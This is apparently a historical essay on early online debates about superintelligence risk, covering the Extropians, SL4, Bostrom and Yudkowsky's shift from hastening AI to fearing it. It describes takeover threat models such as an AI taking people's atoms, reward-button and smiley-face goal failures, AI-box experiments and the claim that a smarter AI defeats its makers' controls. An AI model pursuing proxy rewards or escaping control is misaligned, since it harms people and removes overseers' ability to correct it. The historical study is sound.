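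Kurzweil began that reply by listing Joy's three dangers, including robots more intelligent than people, and asked who could say they would stay friendly. He then proposed safeguards for biology and nanotechnology but none for the robots. The comparison with computer viruses doesn't show how to control robots more intelligent than people, because the people who write antivirus software are more intelligent than the viruses.

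### How far Kurzweil was a warner

Kurzweil warned of danger more than his reputation as an optimist suggests. In his 1995 talk he told the story of the man who invented chess and asked the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. In one version the emperor goes bankrupt, and in another the inventor is beheaded. Computing power had doubled about 32 times since the early 1940s, which put the world halfway across the board, and Kurzweil said it was "not yet clear which outcome we're headed for". Joy reports his estimate that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for a risk of almost 50%. The philosopher John Leslie, who studied human extinction, put the risk at 30% or more.

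Kurzweil was even more pessimistic about controlling AI. *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* quotes his statement in the 2005 book that no purely technical strategy would work against dangerous AI, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures that a lesser one has devised. The reviewer replied that this need not be true if people design the greater intelligence, and wanted governments to regulate AI as they do other dangerous technologies. The reviewer also found Kurzweil inconsistent, because he and Joy had argued in the *New York Times* in October 2005 that scientists should not have published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, yet he asked for no comparable restraint in AI.

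Kurzweil described the danger to a large public but asked them to do little about the danger from AI. Yudkowsky made this complaint in June 2002 on SL4, a mailing list for people who took superintelligence for granted. Goertzel had defended Kurzweil there, saying that Kurzweil was putting real effort into helping people understand the Singularity. Goertzel was sure that Kurzweil did this partly to nudge the Singularity in a better direction, less affected by public fear and incomprehension.

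Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, answered that Kurzweil had not seemed to understand him whenever he raised the idea of influencing the Singularity. He argued that Kurzweil wanted to prove it would happen, and that admitting people could improve its chances would weaken this case, because it meant admitting that the Singularity might fail or go badly. Yudkowsky thought this explained why Kurzweil always spoke of copying the brain, which was easier to defend on television, and never of understanding intelligence directly.

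His second charge was that Kurzweil had missed the point of Vinge's idea. In a debate with Vinge, Kurzweil had predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but said the Singularity would not start to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. On another occasion Yudkowsky asked him why AIs that thought a million times as fast as people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil replied that they were another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. In his forecasts, the computing power that $1,000 buys grows from that of one brain to that of a thousand in ten years. That is one doubling a year, the same rate as in the late 1990s, so the forecasts include no speed-up from the arrival of superhuman engineers.

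Yudkowsky found this "absolutely bizarre", but the position is consistent if each doubling is harder than the last by enough to cancel the machines' extra speed. But Kurzweil gave no evidence of that, and it is hard to reconcile with his own law that the pace increases as tools improve.

The charge that Kurzweil had no interest in steering events is fair as a description of his views on AI but too strong in general, since he had proposed specific rules for nanotechnology less than two years earlier. Goertzel's defence also has some merit, because people who have never heard of superintelligence can't do anything about it. Yudkowsky conceded that Kurzweil was probably doing more good than harm, if only by accident, because his readers might search the web for "Singularity" and find the Singularity Institute.

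## How a magazine and two mailing lists brought the group together

Kurzweil reached the public through books and lectures, but most of the others who argued about superintelligence in the 1990s first found each other through *Extropy*, a small magazine, and the email list that grew out of it. Few had known anyone nearby who shared their interest. In Shapira's podcast interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel recalled that he had only a few half-interested friends until he found others on the web who had spent decades wondering how to make thinking machines.

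### The magazine and the institute

Max More, who started the magazine, grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, described a boy who sketched rocket boots and moved on from comic books to science fiction, anarchism, free-market economics and life extension. More told McClellan that these interests "seemed to share a common theme of overcoming limits". As an Oxford student in the mid-1980s, More became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, which freezes people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. He then moved to Los Angeles to take a doctorate in philosophy.

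There he and a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow brought out the first issue of *Extropy* in August or September 1988. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical essay on the movement, puts the print run at 50 copies. More meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy and used the word loosely for order, intelligence and capacity for growth. The magazine ran to 17 printed issues. Reboil's index of them, also titled *Extropy*, lists six articles by the nanotechnology writer J. Storrs Hall, four by Szabo, and two each by Moravec, Benford and several others. More reviewed Moravec's *Mind Children* in the second issue, so readers met the idea of machines replacing people almost from the start.

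Machine intelligence was still only one of dozens of subjects. In *Extropy Institute information*, a notice to the mailing list, More (1997) summarized the magazine's contents, beginning with life extension and going on to smart drugs, investments, encryption and ways to abolish the income tax. Machine intelligence came near the end, between competing currencies and experimental communities.

More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, with the futurist FM-2030 as the third founding member, according to *The Subculture*, an account of the movement. The Institute published a newsletter, organised conferences and ran the email list, which opened in 1991. More recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter that two graduate students with no money had started the Institute, which was "not the best way to start an organization". In 1995 its headquarters was an office upstairs in his apartment,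 and he admitted to McClellan that the Institute was barely getting by. The Los Angeles members spent a Sunday afternoon discussing what to do, with ideas including courses in future studies and a cable news programme that would report newly discovered genes and faster chips instead of disasters.

The Institute also held five conferences, called Extro, between 1994 and 2001. Moravec gave the main address at the first, on "The Age of Robots". Minsky followed in 1995, Drexler in 1997 and Kurzweil in 2001. The programmes in Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* suggest that the danger from machines was slow to become a subject of its own. In 1997 Minsky, Hanson and three others debated whether AI would arrive gradually or as a singularity. In 1999, when the main theme was biotechnology, a panel discussed whether superintelligences would converge or diverge. No session's title mentioned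 making them safe until 2001, when Yudkowsky, then 21, was among the speakers at "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". Another panel that year discussed how to overcome resistance from "technophobes", and the Institute described the event as part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against people such as Joy.

### Who joined, and how many

Cryonics, science fiction and libertarian politics brought in most of the members whose stories survive. Regina Pancake, who worked for a company that made props for science fiction films, signed up to be frozen after a car crash and met the Extropians that way. McClellan reported that many others had come by the same route. Cryonics gave people a personal stake in fast progress, because a frozen person can be revived only if technology improves enormously. This helps explain why many Extropians worried more about delay than about machines.

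Mecsepbeef, a game designer who read Drexler, Sagan and Asimov, wrote in *New Member Intro & Mailing List Approval Procedure* (2000) that they had arrived through a link on a sceptics' website, and added that they were not a libertarian. In the short memoir *my recollection of how this all got started*, another member thinks they came over from the technology news site Slashdot and is "pretty sure nanobots or cryonics were involved".

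The politics both attracted and repelled people. Goertzel, who called himself an anarcho-socialist, told Shapira that the libertarians annoyed him greatly but there was nowhere else to go. Goertzel met the programmer Sasha Chislenko through the list and later hired him for his AI company, Webmind. Chislenko had left the Soviet Union with a lasting hatred of government, and the two were able to work together even though they disagreed about almost everything except technology.

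McClellan gave the best contemporary figures for the group's size. In March 1995 the Institute had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people followed the list. At the 1997 rate of $30 a year, 360 members would have brought in about $11,000, which fits More's account of its finances. Goertzel wrote in 2000 that the magazine had had "several thousand subscribers" before it moved to the web. Both statements could be true, since readers could buy the magazine without joining the Institute. But McClellan's figures are safer, because Goertzel gave no source and that many subscribers should have left More less short of money.

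### What the archives can show

The list's surviving archive starts in July 1996, when the list moved to a new server and More (1996) reposted the group's creed, *The Extropian Principles*, for newer subscribers. A few days later, in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, he told a member that no archive existed for the first five years. Harvey Newstrom, an early member, recalled in *Re: Nextropians* (June 1999) that the list had once been open only to paying members, who were not allowed to copy its messages to anyone else.

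When Yudkowsky learned of this in 1999, he was horrified and compared the loss to the burning of an ancient library. More told him to relax, saying that he himself had practically everything since 1991 or 1992. More's two statements are consistent if he meant in 1996 that there was no public archive. Either way, outsiders can't check what members said about superintelligence in the years when the group was forming.

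One count survives from that period. In *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, NetSurfer (1994) forwarded figures showing that 21 people sent 24 messages over about a week in late May and early June 1994. He joked that the list had quietened down since a certain member left, so the count reflects a lull. The public archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day and 65 per author. *Extropians By Subject*, an index of the messages from August 2000, lists 1,633 for that month, or 53 a day.

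These counts show that the list was busy, but not how many subscribers read without writing or how many cared about AI. The August 2000 subject lines run from anti-ageing drugs and genetically modified rice to copyright, gun laws and the safety of tofu, and only a small minority mention AI, robots or the Singularity. Subject lines are only a rough guide, since one can cover a long argument. The dates are not fully reliable either. The index for that month runs from 1996 to 2036, presumably because some senders' clocks were wrong.

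The archive is nevertheless better evidence than anyone's memory, because people wrote the messages without knowing how things would turn out. It includes messages that their writers later regretted, such as one Bostrom wrote about race in 1996, and some of the earliest detailed arguments about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

### Would a superintelligence be good?

In December 1998, Bostrom and the 19-year-old Yudkowsky argued about whether people should build particular values into a superintelligence. Bostrom had written that a sufficiently intelligent machine would probably recognise what was good but might not want to do it. Some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he saw no reason why this should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He therefore wanted to give machines strong moral motives and a moral system that placed great value on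 human survival.

Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted to program an AI to seek correct answers. He thought giving it a fixed set of answers was far more dangerous, because the programmers might make a mistake or the values might conflict. He imagined a machine ordered to keep humans alive but given too rigid a definition of "human". It might preserve people for billions of years while forbidding them to upload their minds or even relieve their boredom, and he would have preferred a quick death.

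He expected any initial errors either to cancel out, so that the machine would reach the right moral conclusions, or to build up until it was both intelligent and insane. He gave built-in controls a 1% chance of leading to paradise rather than extermination. If people also had to impose lasting controls on human minds, he cut the chance by another factor of 100. He also thought nobody could stop or divert the Singularity, which he compared to a three-billion-ton truck.

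Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that people should climb onto the truck as early as possible and try to get into the driver's seat. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they got the values wrong, Bostrom answered, "Then possibly we're fucked." But he thought sensible safeguards could make this less likely. For example, the moral system could let humans or their descendants overrule its other laws by democratic vote. He hoped to use the Christmas holiday to write a paper on controlling a superintelligence.

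They also disagreed about whether people should make sure superintelligences were kind to humans. Yudkowsky wrote that doing so would be immoral. Bostrom thought people should do it even if it were slightly immoral, because they wanted to survive. He added that it was a sensible precaution even from Yudkowsky's point of view, since human life might turn out to have great moral value.

Two arguments that later became central to AI safety already appear here. Bostrom's claim that intelligence does not guarantee good motives is now known as the orthogonality thesis, a name he gave it in 2012. Yudkowsky's immortal prisoners show a machine carrying out a badly worded instruction, as in Wiener's bottle factory. Each man was stronger on the point that the other neglected. Yudkowsky gave no good reason to expect a machine to converge on moral truth, and wrote that he hoped and prayed it would. Bostrom's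 democratic safeguard has the same weakness as the rule it was meant to correct, because somebody must define who may vote. If every copy of an upload had a vote, an upload could win an election by copying itself a million times.

### Haste, delay and spare atoms

Yudkowsky also wanted to build the machines quickly because he feared a war fought with nanotechnology more than he feared them. In a March 1999 message he gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it". His realistic estimate for a self-improving AI was 2020, but he expected the war before 2015. He thought human beings could not upgrade themselves into superintelligences until about 2040. Given these dates, he thought AI offered the best chance of rescue and that people could not be choosy about what kind.

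A list member who wrote as den Otter quoted these estimates in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* and drew the opposite conclusion. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated the danger of war and underestimated the danger of the Powers, a term from Vinge's fiction for superintelligent beings. He argued that any Power other than oneself was an unacceptable threat, because a human could not predict it and would be completely at its mercy. A rational person should therefore accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself. Den Otter suggested moving to Mars in the meantime, out of range of the war, and continuing research on uploading there.

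The nanotechnology war has not happened, so the forecast that justified Yudkowsky's hurry was wrong. People who want to speed up AI still often make a similar argument, that it could save humanity from other disasters. Den Otter's advice is flawed because only one person can become the first Power. If many people followed it, they would have to race each other, which is the situation Vinge thought most dangerous.

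The same day, Yudkowsky pointed out that much of this depended on whether all superintelligences eventually reach the same conclusions. Who or what becomes the first superintelligence matters a great deal only if they remain sensitive to their starting values. He weighed that possibility against another danger, that an early and only slightly superhuman mind would run amok before it became wise.

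Billy Brown, another participant, saw little danger. He argued that an AI able to improve itself quickly would soon move on to technologies far beyond nanotechnology, and he couldn't imagine it worrying about its supply of atoms. Bostrom answered that if the AI were even slightly better off with people's atoms than without them, everyone could die, unless its makers had been wise enough to make sure it was ethical. Three months earlier, Bostrom had pointed out that the universe has enough resources to spare some for humans. An AI would therefore lose little by sharing them, but it would still need a reason to share.

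Yudkowsky had already turned the same problem into a puzzle. In *Singularity Mind-Benders* (Yudkowsky, 1999), mortals refuse to create a superintelligence because they know it might exterminate them for their atoms. The superintelligence would gladly give up a quadrillionth of its computing power in return for existing, but nobody can bargain with it until it exists, and by then people have no way to hold it to the bargain. Researchers who now discuss making deals with AI systems face a version of this problem, although they can talk to the systems beforehand.

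By August, Yudkowsky was describing how quickly the Singularity might happen. Leitl had said that people would have to cross "a sea of turmoil" first. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Singularity?* that a worldwide computer network, some self-improving AI code and a poorly protected nanotechnology laboratory would be enough to cause it, and that everything would be over before anyone had time to panic. He added, "Or at least that's the idea."

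### How common the worry was

Nobody polled the list about these dangers, but the same small group argued about them in 1998 and 1999, and most members wrote about other things. McClellan heard the Los Angeles Extropians talk about immortality, multiple bodies and parties at the edge of the universe, and his long article mentions no one who was afraid of machines. Max More told him that environmental activists often deliberately exaggerated their visions of doom.

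Concern was common among the people who discussed superintelligent AI, but it took many forms. In an October 2000 message, *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, Leitl did not consider the new Singularity Institute much of a threat, because it had few resources and had renounced evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by random variation and selection. He was more worried about de Garis, military laboratories and people who wrote self-spreading programs. The message also quotes Goertzel, who had no "big" concerns about an AI becoming evil through motives of its own.

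Optimists also disagreed about the future. Giulio Prisco, an Italian writer who joined the list in the late 1990s, enjoyed its mood but thought the dates predicted there were unrealistic. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco says that recent AI has made him much more hopeful, but that More now doubts language models will lead to superintelligence.

### The minority and SL4

Goertzel remembers a deeper division. He told Shapira that one group on the list believed upgraded humans would continue to run things. These humans might fly, live indefinitely and have higher IQs, but they would still be recognisably human. Another group, "maybe 10%" of the list, thought it obvious that physics allowed minds far beyond any upgraded human. He and Yudkowsky belonged to the second group. Goertzel argued that nobody thinks evolution made the cheetah the fastest runner that physics allows, and that there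 is no more reason to think it made humans as intelligent as physics allows.

The 10% is Goertzel's guess from memory, and no archive can confirm it. If it applied to the 860 or so people McClellan counted, the minority would have had fewer than 90 members. Other evidence suggests that the two groups were less sharply divided. Most of those who commented on Vinge's ideas in 1998 accepted that superhuman minds were possible, and many transhumanists hoped to become such minds themselves. In an essay of 2000, Goertzel described the Extropians as a whole as wanting to get rid of governments, moral strictures and "eventually humanity itself". He was writing as a hostile critic and may have exaggerated in the other direction, but this description is hard to reconcile with his later memory that nine-tenths of them expected humans to stay in charge.

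Goertzel's memory may also be wrong about how fast he expected the change to be. He now says that, like Yudkowsky, he expected AI to advance very rapidly once it reached human level. The two agreed on how far machines could go, but in October 2000, in *Re: \`friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky described Goertzel as thinking of an AI that grew more intelligent slowly and still worked within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to change his mind, or at least to persuade him to design for the faster case. Goertzel may have changed his view later, or Yudkowsky may have misunderstood him.

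Yudkowsky made the division explicit with a scale of "future shock". In a notice titled *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, the Foresight Institute invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance", at which they would find lower levels boring and higher ones flaky. Level Four, the highest, covered the Singularity and minds vastly greater than human ones.

His first separate list had a more practical purpose. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, announced it for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He said Extropians had complained of too little discussion of what to do now, too many poor messages, and a lack of participants with the resources to do anything. So he would approve each new member himself. Since the group had plenty of brains and little money, he was prepared to let in "any random millionaire" with a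 mild interest. Members could discuss business and project proposals at length, but each exchange about an opinion article had to end after one response and the author's reply. To continue it, they had to write a new article or go back to the Extropians.

The charter also banned nearly all discussion of ethics and any discussion of whether a future was desirable in principle. The list was for people who had already decided to go ahead, so the argument Bostrom and Yudkowsky had just had would have been off-topic. According to Goertzel's essay, discussions on this list led to the Singularity Institute.

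SL4 opened on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, five months before the Institute's founding. It covered much the same subject but allowed the debates that the earlier list had excluded. Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued there about Friendly AI. Other members included Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on digital money, and Justin Corwin, who reported on experiments in which one person played a confined AI and tried to talk another into releasing it. The memoir *my recollection* also names Hanson, Drexler, More and the cryptographer Hal Finney, but leaves uncertain which of them wrote on SL4 and which on the Extropians list.

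The memoir says that a major topic was whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default, and that Yudkowsky argued it would be dangerous. It gives no date, but his messages of 1998 and 1999 say something close to the opposite, so the author must be remembering a later period. The memoir is more reliable about when members began to meet in an online chat room. It says this happened after a couple of years, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, announced the first such chat two years after the list opened.

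In that announcement he described SL4 as a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one. Moderators could step in, and members preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics. A page on the SL4 site described the chat room, unlike the list, as "sometimes newbie-friendly". Goertzel calls SL4 an extremist offshoot, which fits its subject but suggests more hostility than there was. The Extropy Institute lent its server for the first chat, and the Singularity Institute had sponsored the Extropians' conference the year before.

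Some Extropians were probably glad to see the subject move. In *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, in September 2000, Leitl demanded evidence for Yudkowsky's proposed "sysop", a superintelligence that would look after everyone. He complained that he was "getting sick of" repeated descriptions of how wonderful it would be. In a discussion forwarded to the list under the same title, Yudkowsky asked another participant whether he wanted to "take this to SL4".

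### What the lists' habits allowed

People did not need credentials to join the Extropians list. More wrote in a 1997 notice that the Institute was open to anyone who shared its goals, not just to professional scientists and philosophers. Yudkowsky had no degree, but he could call a doctoral student completely wrong and get a careful answer within two days. Vinge, Hanson and Bostrom debated there with programmers and students. A university seminar would probably have excluded half of these people, and few journals would have published their arguments.

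Members also liked to attach numbers to their beliefs, as the seven forecasters of 1995 had done. Hanson proposed "idea futures", a market in claims about the future. If a contract pays a dollar when a claim comes true and sells for 30 cents, traders as a group consider the claim about 30% likely. Three members presented a version for the web at the 1995 conference, and a thread from August 2000 included Hanson's slogan "Vote on Values, Bet on Beliefs". Such a market can test predictions of when machines will reach a certain ability. It is useless for the most serious claim in the debate, that superintelligence would kill everyone, because nobody could collect on the bet.

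The openness had limits. For some years the list charged an annual fee after 30 free days. Goertzel once used his free month to suggest that compassion was a universal ethical principle. He got some abuse and a few replies in the style of the libertarian novelist Ayn Rand, and then members returned to their previous topics. He did not pay to stay when the month ended. Anyone who disliked radical free-market politics had to put up with a good deal of it, although the official principles included respect for others and openness to improvement.

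More was also unhappy with the list. In June 1999 he suggested shutting it down while the Institute reconsidered its purpose, and said he wasn't comfortable with people seeing it as the Institute's main list (More 1999, *META*). He liked Hanson's idea of asking members for well-developed essays. Yudkowsky selected members and topics more strictly on his new list, SL4, which raised the level of discussion for people who already accepted that superintelligence was possible and important. A working AI researcher who doubted this had no professional reason to join, and would have met moderators who didn't want to go over the basics again. SL4's members therefore tested their ideas about how to make a superintelligence friendly much harder than they tested their belief that one was coming.

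## How Eliezer Yudkowsky went from hastening superintelligence to fearing it

When Yudkowsky opened SL4 in February 2000, he still wanted a superintelligence as soon as possible and thought its makers should not choose its values. By 2004 he thought a superintelligence built without extraordinary care would exterminate the human race. He changed his mind in several steps, and his essays and messages give dates for most of them.

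### The case for hurrying

Yudkowsky got the idea from Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a September 1998 message, he recalled borrowing *True Names* from a library and reading that history would reach a point where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He first thought that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, at 17, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity".

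Yudkowsky told the Extropians about his essay on 18 November 1996. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, wrote that the essay tried to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". It also offered "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an interim meaning of life. He argued that problems are hard only for a certain level of intelligence, and that slightly more intelligence can make an impossible problem obvious. If so, the best way to attack almost any problem is to create something more intelligent first.

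The announcement is more reliable evidence than the essay of what Yudkowsky thought in 1996. A reader of *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could not find a copy of the essay from before 2000, and by then he had added links to the Singularity Institute.

### Why he expected a clever machine to be good

Yudkowsky at first found it obvious that greater intelligence would bring better morals, since he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics. By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he later reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of essays he wrote in 2008 about his early mistakes. He warned that he was working from memory, because rereading his old writings was too painful.

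The argument began by admitting that life might have no meaning, so that no outcome would be better than any other. If p is the probability that life does have meaning, the expected value of building a superintelligence is:

p × (value of building it if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

Yudkowsky argued that people could act as if life has meaning, because if it has none, no choice is better than any other. They didn't know what the meaning was, and philosophers had failed to agree on it for 2,500 years, but he thought a superintelligence could find out. He also assumed that it would act on the answer, because he believed that any mind that understood what it should do would be compelled to do it. On this view, anyone who predicted that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity was saying either that this was the right thing to do or that nothing was right.

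The step about the zero is sound, but the argument leaves out a third possibility. A machine might exterminate people because its makers had given it a goal that required doing so, although the machine neither believed this was right nor cared whether it was. The first term would then be hugely negative, and the formula doesn't rule that out.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, gave a "moderate probability" to a superintelligence concluding that all goals have zero value and shutting down. This did not trouble him. "Who cares?" he wrote, since he thought that a case in which nothing matters could be left out of any decision unless it was certain. He expected disastrous goals mainly if programmers insisted on fixing the goals themselves, which was his complaint against Bostrom in December of that year. Bostrom also wanted to take as many precautions as time allowed. Yudkowsky replied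 that circumstances could change how much harm a delay did, but could not make the delay beneficial.

### The machine he planned

Yudkowsky planned to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could understand and rewrite its own code. Max More had doubted that human-level AI would quickly become superintelligent, which Yudkowsky considered the best objection in the 1998 debate. He replied that a more intelligent program could write itself more efficient code, which would make it even more intelligent on the same computer. If each gain leads to another half as large, the gains add up to only twice the first one and the program stops improving. If each leads to another at least as large, the program keeps improving until something else stops it.

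He then strengthened More's case by noting that nearly all people have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that every mind gets stuck at that level. His own "Algernon's Law" also supported More's case. It held that any simple improvement to the human mind must have an evolutionary disadvantage, or evolution would have made it already. He answered that people have never rewired their own brains, so human history can't show what a mind of human intelligence would do if it could. He guessed that a seed AI would get stuck below human level, where it had to understand its own architecture, and would then quickly surpass people. If it did stop at human level, he expected it to break through within ten years. If he was right about the speed, its makers would have very little time to correct bad values, but at this stage he didn't expect it to have any.

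The following year, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote a full strategy, *The Plan to Singularity*, which set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for the seed AI. These dates were his estimate of the deadline for preventing the nanotechnology war he feared, not the dates he thought most likely.

Yudkowsky didn't think one team could afford to build a mind, so he planned for volunteers around the world to develop the core as open-source software. Businesses would use it first as an intelligent debugger and then as a general programming aid, and their money and improvements would speed up the work. When the program was ready, the project would run it on rented supercomputers. A non-profit institute would start with one or two full-time developers and look for rich supporters in Silicon Valley. He estimated that it took at least a thousand readers to produce one useful recruit. Programming did become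 one of the first big markets for general AI, but private companies entered that market with language models, which learn from huge amounts of text.

Yudkowsky also expected opposition. He thought supporters should resist attempts to regulate AI and evade the rules if governments passed them, and that in some circumstances the project might have to move to Australia or even China. If the project could reach the Singularity without the subject becoming a public issue, he thought that perhaps it should, which would have given people who had never heard of the plan no say in it. He did forbid lying to newcomers. An introductory article could leave out the more shocking parts, but nothing in it should turn out to be false when the reader learned the rest.

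### The Singularity Institute and its first donor

At a Foresight Institute gathering in May 2000, Yudkowsky discussed starting an organisation with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. That July he founded the Singularity Institute, which later became known for warning against superintelligence but began as an attempt to build one. Atkins provided the start-up money. Burden et al. describe the institute's mission as building safe advanced AI because of the enormous good it could do. In a note he added to the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wrote that he now understood seed AI better and might need fewer resources. The institute had dropped the open-source project, and a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages.

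Yudkowsky changed his mind partly out of concern for Atkins, the donor paying for his work. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalled thinking in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. His own theory let him dismiss this, because in a meaningless world nobody is obliged to respect anyone's preferences. But people with that preference would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected it, and he hated the idea of a fight over the Singularity. He also thought Atkins would probably rather not die, whether or not life had meaning, and he believed that someone who helps you should not come to regret it.

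So he started to design a fallback morality, in case the machine found no meaning of life. He thought he was fixing a small flaw in a nearly perfect theory. But for the first time he had to work out how to put a morality into a program, instead of trusting the program to discover one. He later said that his reasons for starting didn't matter, and that practice in working through the details made him better at the problem.

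*Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP*, a message he wrote in September 2000, supports this account. In it he said that, unlike two years earlier, he believed programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life". If Atkins was already paying when the thought occurred to him, it probably dates from mid-2000. The first step was small, because he still expected the machine to look for the meaning of life and was confident that he could make it friendly.

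### *Creating Friendly AI*

In April 2001 Yudkowsky sent a draft of his design to the Extropians for comment, and on 3 May he published a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), which defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity. The finished text, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), followed on 15 June and ran to nearly 280 pages. In it, Yudkowsky ruled out any method that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since such methods would fail as the AI improved. He also advised designers to assume that they could not restrain it by force.

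The AI would have only one ultimate goal, Friendliness. Everything else it did, including improving itself, would be a means to that goal, and it would stop wanting to do anything it predicted would no longer serve Friendliness. In *Novamente goal system*, a March 2002 message to SL4, Ben Goertzel adopted a very similar top goal for the AI he was designing.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat what programmers told it about Friendliness as evidence of what they meant, not as a final definition, and to revise its understanding as it learned more. It should recognise a programmer's mistake as a mistake. He wrote that a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if one programmer had misunderstood what that was, and that a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them had.

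He illustrated this with an imaginary planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side was safer and send the cars there. This dispute is easier to settle than most moral disputes because the parties share a goal. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not think of an interesting real issue that people had argued entirely in such terms.

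The design combined Bostrom's 1998 position, that people should give the machine its initial values, with Yudkowsky's, that it should keep looking for better answers.

He also considered an AI that is asked to solve a famous mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a computer to do it, killing everyone. He replied that this story is frightening only because everyone who hears it knows the AI is behaving badly, and that an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement might not need any compromises in its design. But an AI can understand a judgement perfectly and still not act on it, as Bostrom had pointed out in 1998. The reply works only if Friendliness is the machine's goal, and nobody knew how to give a machine that goal.

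The text did not call for a halt. Its contents page puts minus signs next to regulation and relinquishment and a plus sign next to "selective support", which meant backing safer technologies so that they would arrive first.

### Asking what people would want

By May 2004 his tone had changed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) compared building a Friendly AI with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species". To wipe out humanity, he argued, programmers need only try things until a few work, without necessarily understanding why, and combine them into something that improves itself. Faster computers would make this easier every year but would not help with Friendliness at all.

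Yudkowsky gave two examples of how a goal could go wrong. If people rewarded an AI by pressing a button whenever it pleased them, it might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its reward. An AI that learned to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In both cases, the programmers chose a sign of success that works well while the AI is weak, but a stronger AI would pursue the sign instead of what it stood for.

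Most of the essay is about what a Friendly AI should do if someone managed to build one. Yudkowsky began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to apply the same idea to all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished they were and had "grown up farther together". It would act only where those wishes agreed.

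A strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so agreement did not mean a majority vote. Preventing something would also take much less agreement than making it happen. For example, the AI might predict an 80% chance that people in the very distant future will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. It should not make people eat cheesecake now, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying all of it. If the predictions became too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

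This proposal was an answer to who should choose the machine's values, but it is hard to see how anyone could check the result. Yudkowsky accepted that some extrapolated wishes would be incomprehensible to the people whose wishes they supposedly were. He also wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's real will while Fred objects. He thought an AI needed different precautions, but people would have at least as much trouble telling a correct extrapolation from a fault in the program. Burden et al. add that he left open how much agreement would be enough, and they regard the proposal as a design philosophy, not a blueprint.

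Yudkowsky thought that choosing a goal for an AI was easier than giving it any chosen goal without accidentally killing everyone. He considered a third task, keeping the goal stable while the AI rewrote itself, "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". He was too optimistic about that, since he and several colleagues spent part of the next three years studying the mathematical limits of systems that reason about themselves.

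### His verdict on his early work

Yudkowsky has told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and was undecided about his work from 2002 and 2003. His disavowal covers *Creating Friendly AI* but not the 2004 proposal. *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* treats everything he wrote about AI before 2006 as obsolete, including both.

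In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky blamed his standards of argument more than his enthusiasm for technology. He had been good at finding flaws in other people's positions but had never examined his own as severely. He had also excused vague ideas by arguing that nanotechnology might kill everyone before superintelligence arrived, so he had to use the best concepts he had. He now held that having an excuse does not change the outcome, and that nobody should build a superintelligence on a provisional understanding. This is a good rule against haste, but it does not guarantee that his later views are right, because someone skilled at defending a favourite conclusion can also defend a pessimistic one.

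Burden et al. could not find a date for when the institute as a whole moved from creating advanced AI to dealing with its dangers. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, a task that does not require it to build anything.

### The objections to Yudkowsky

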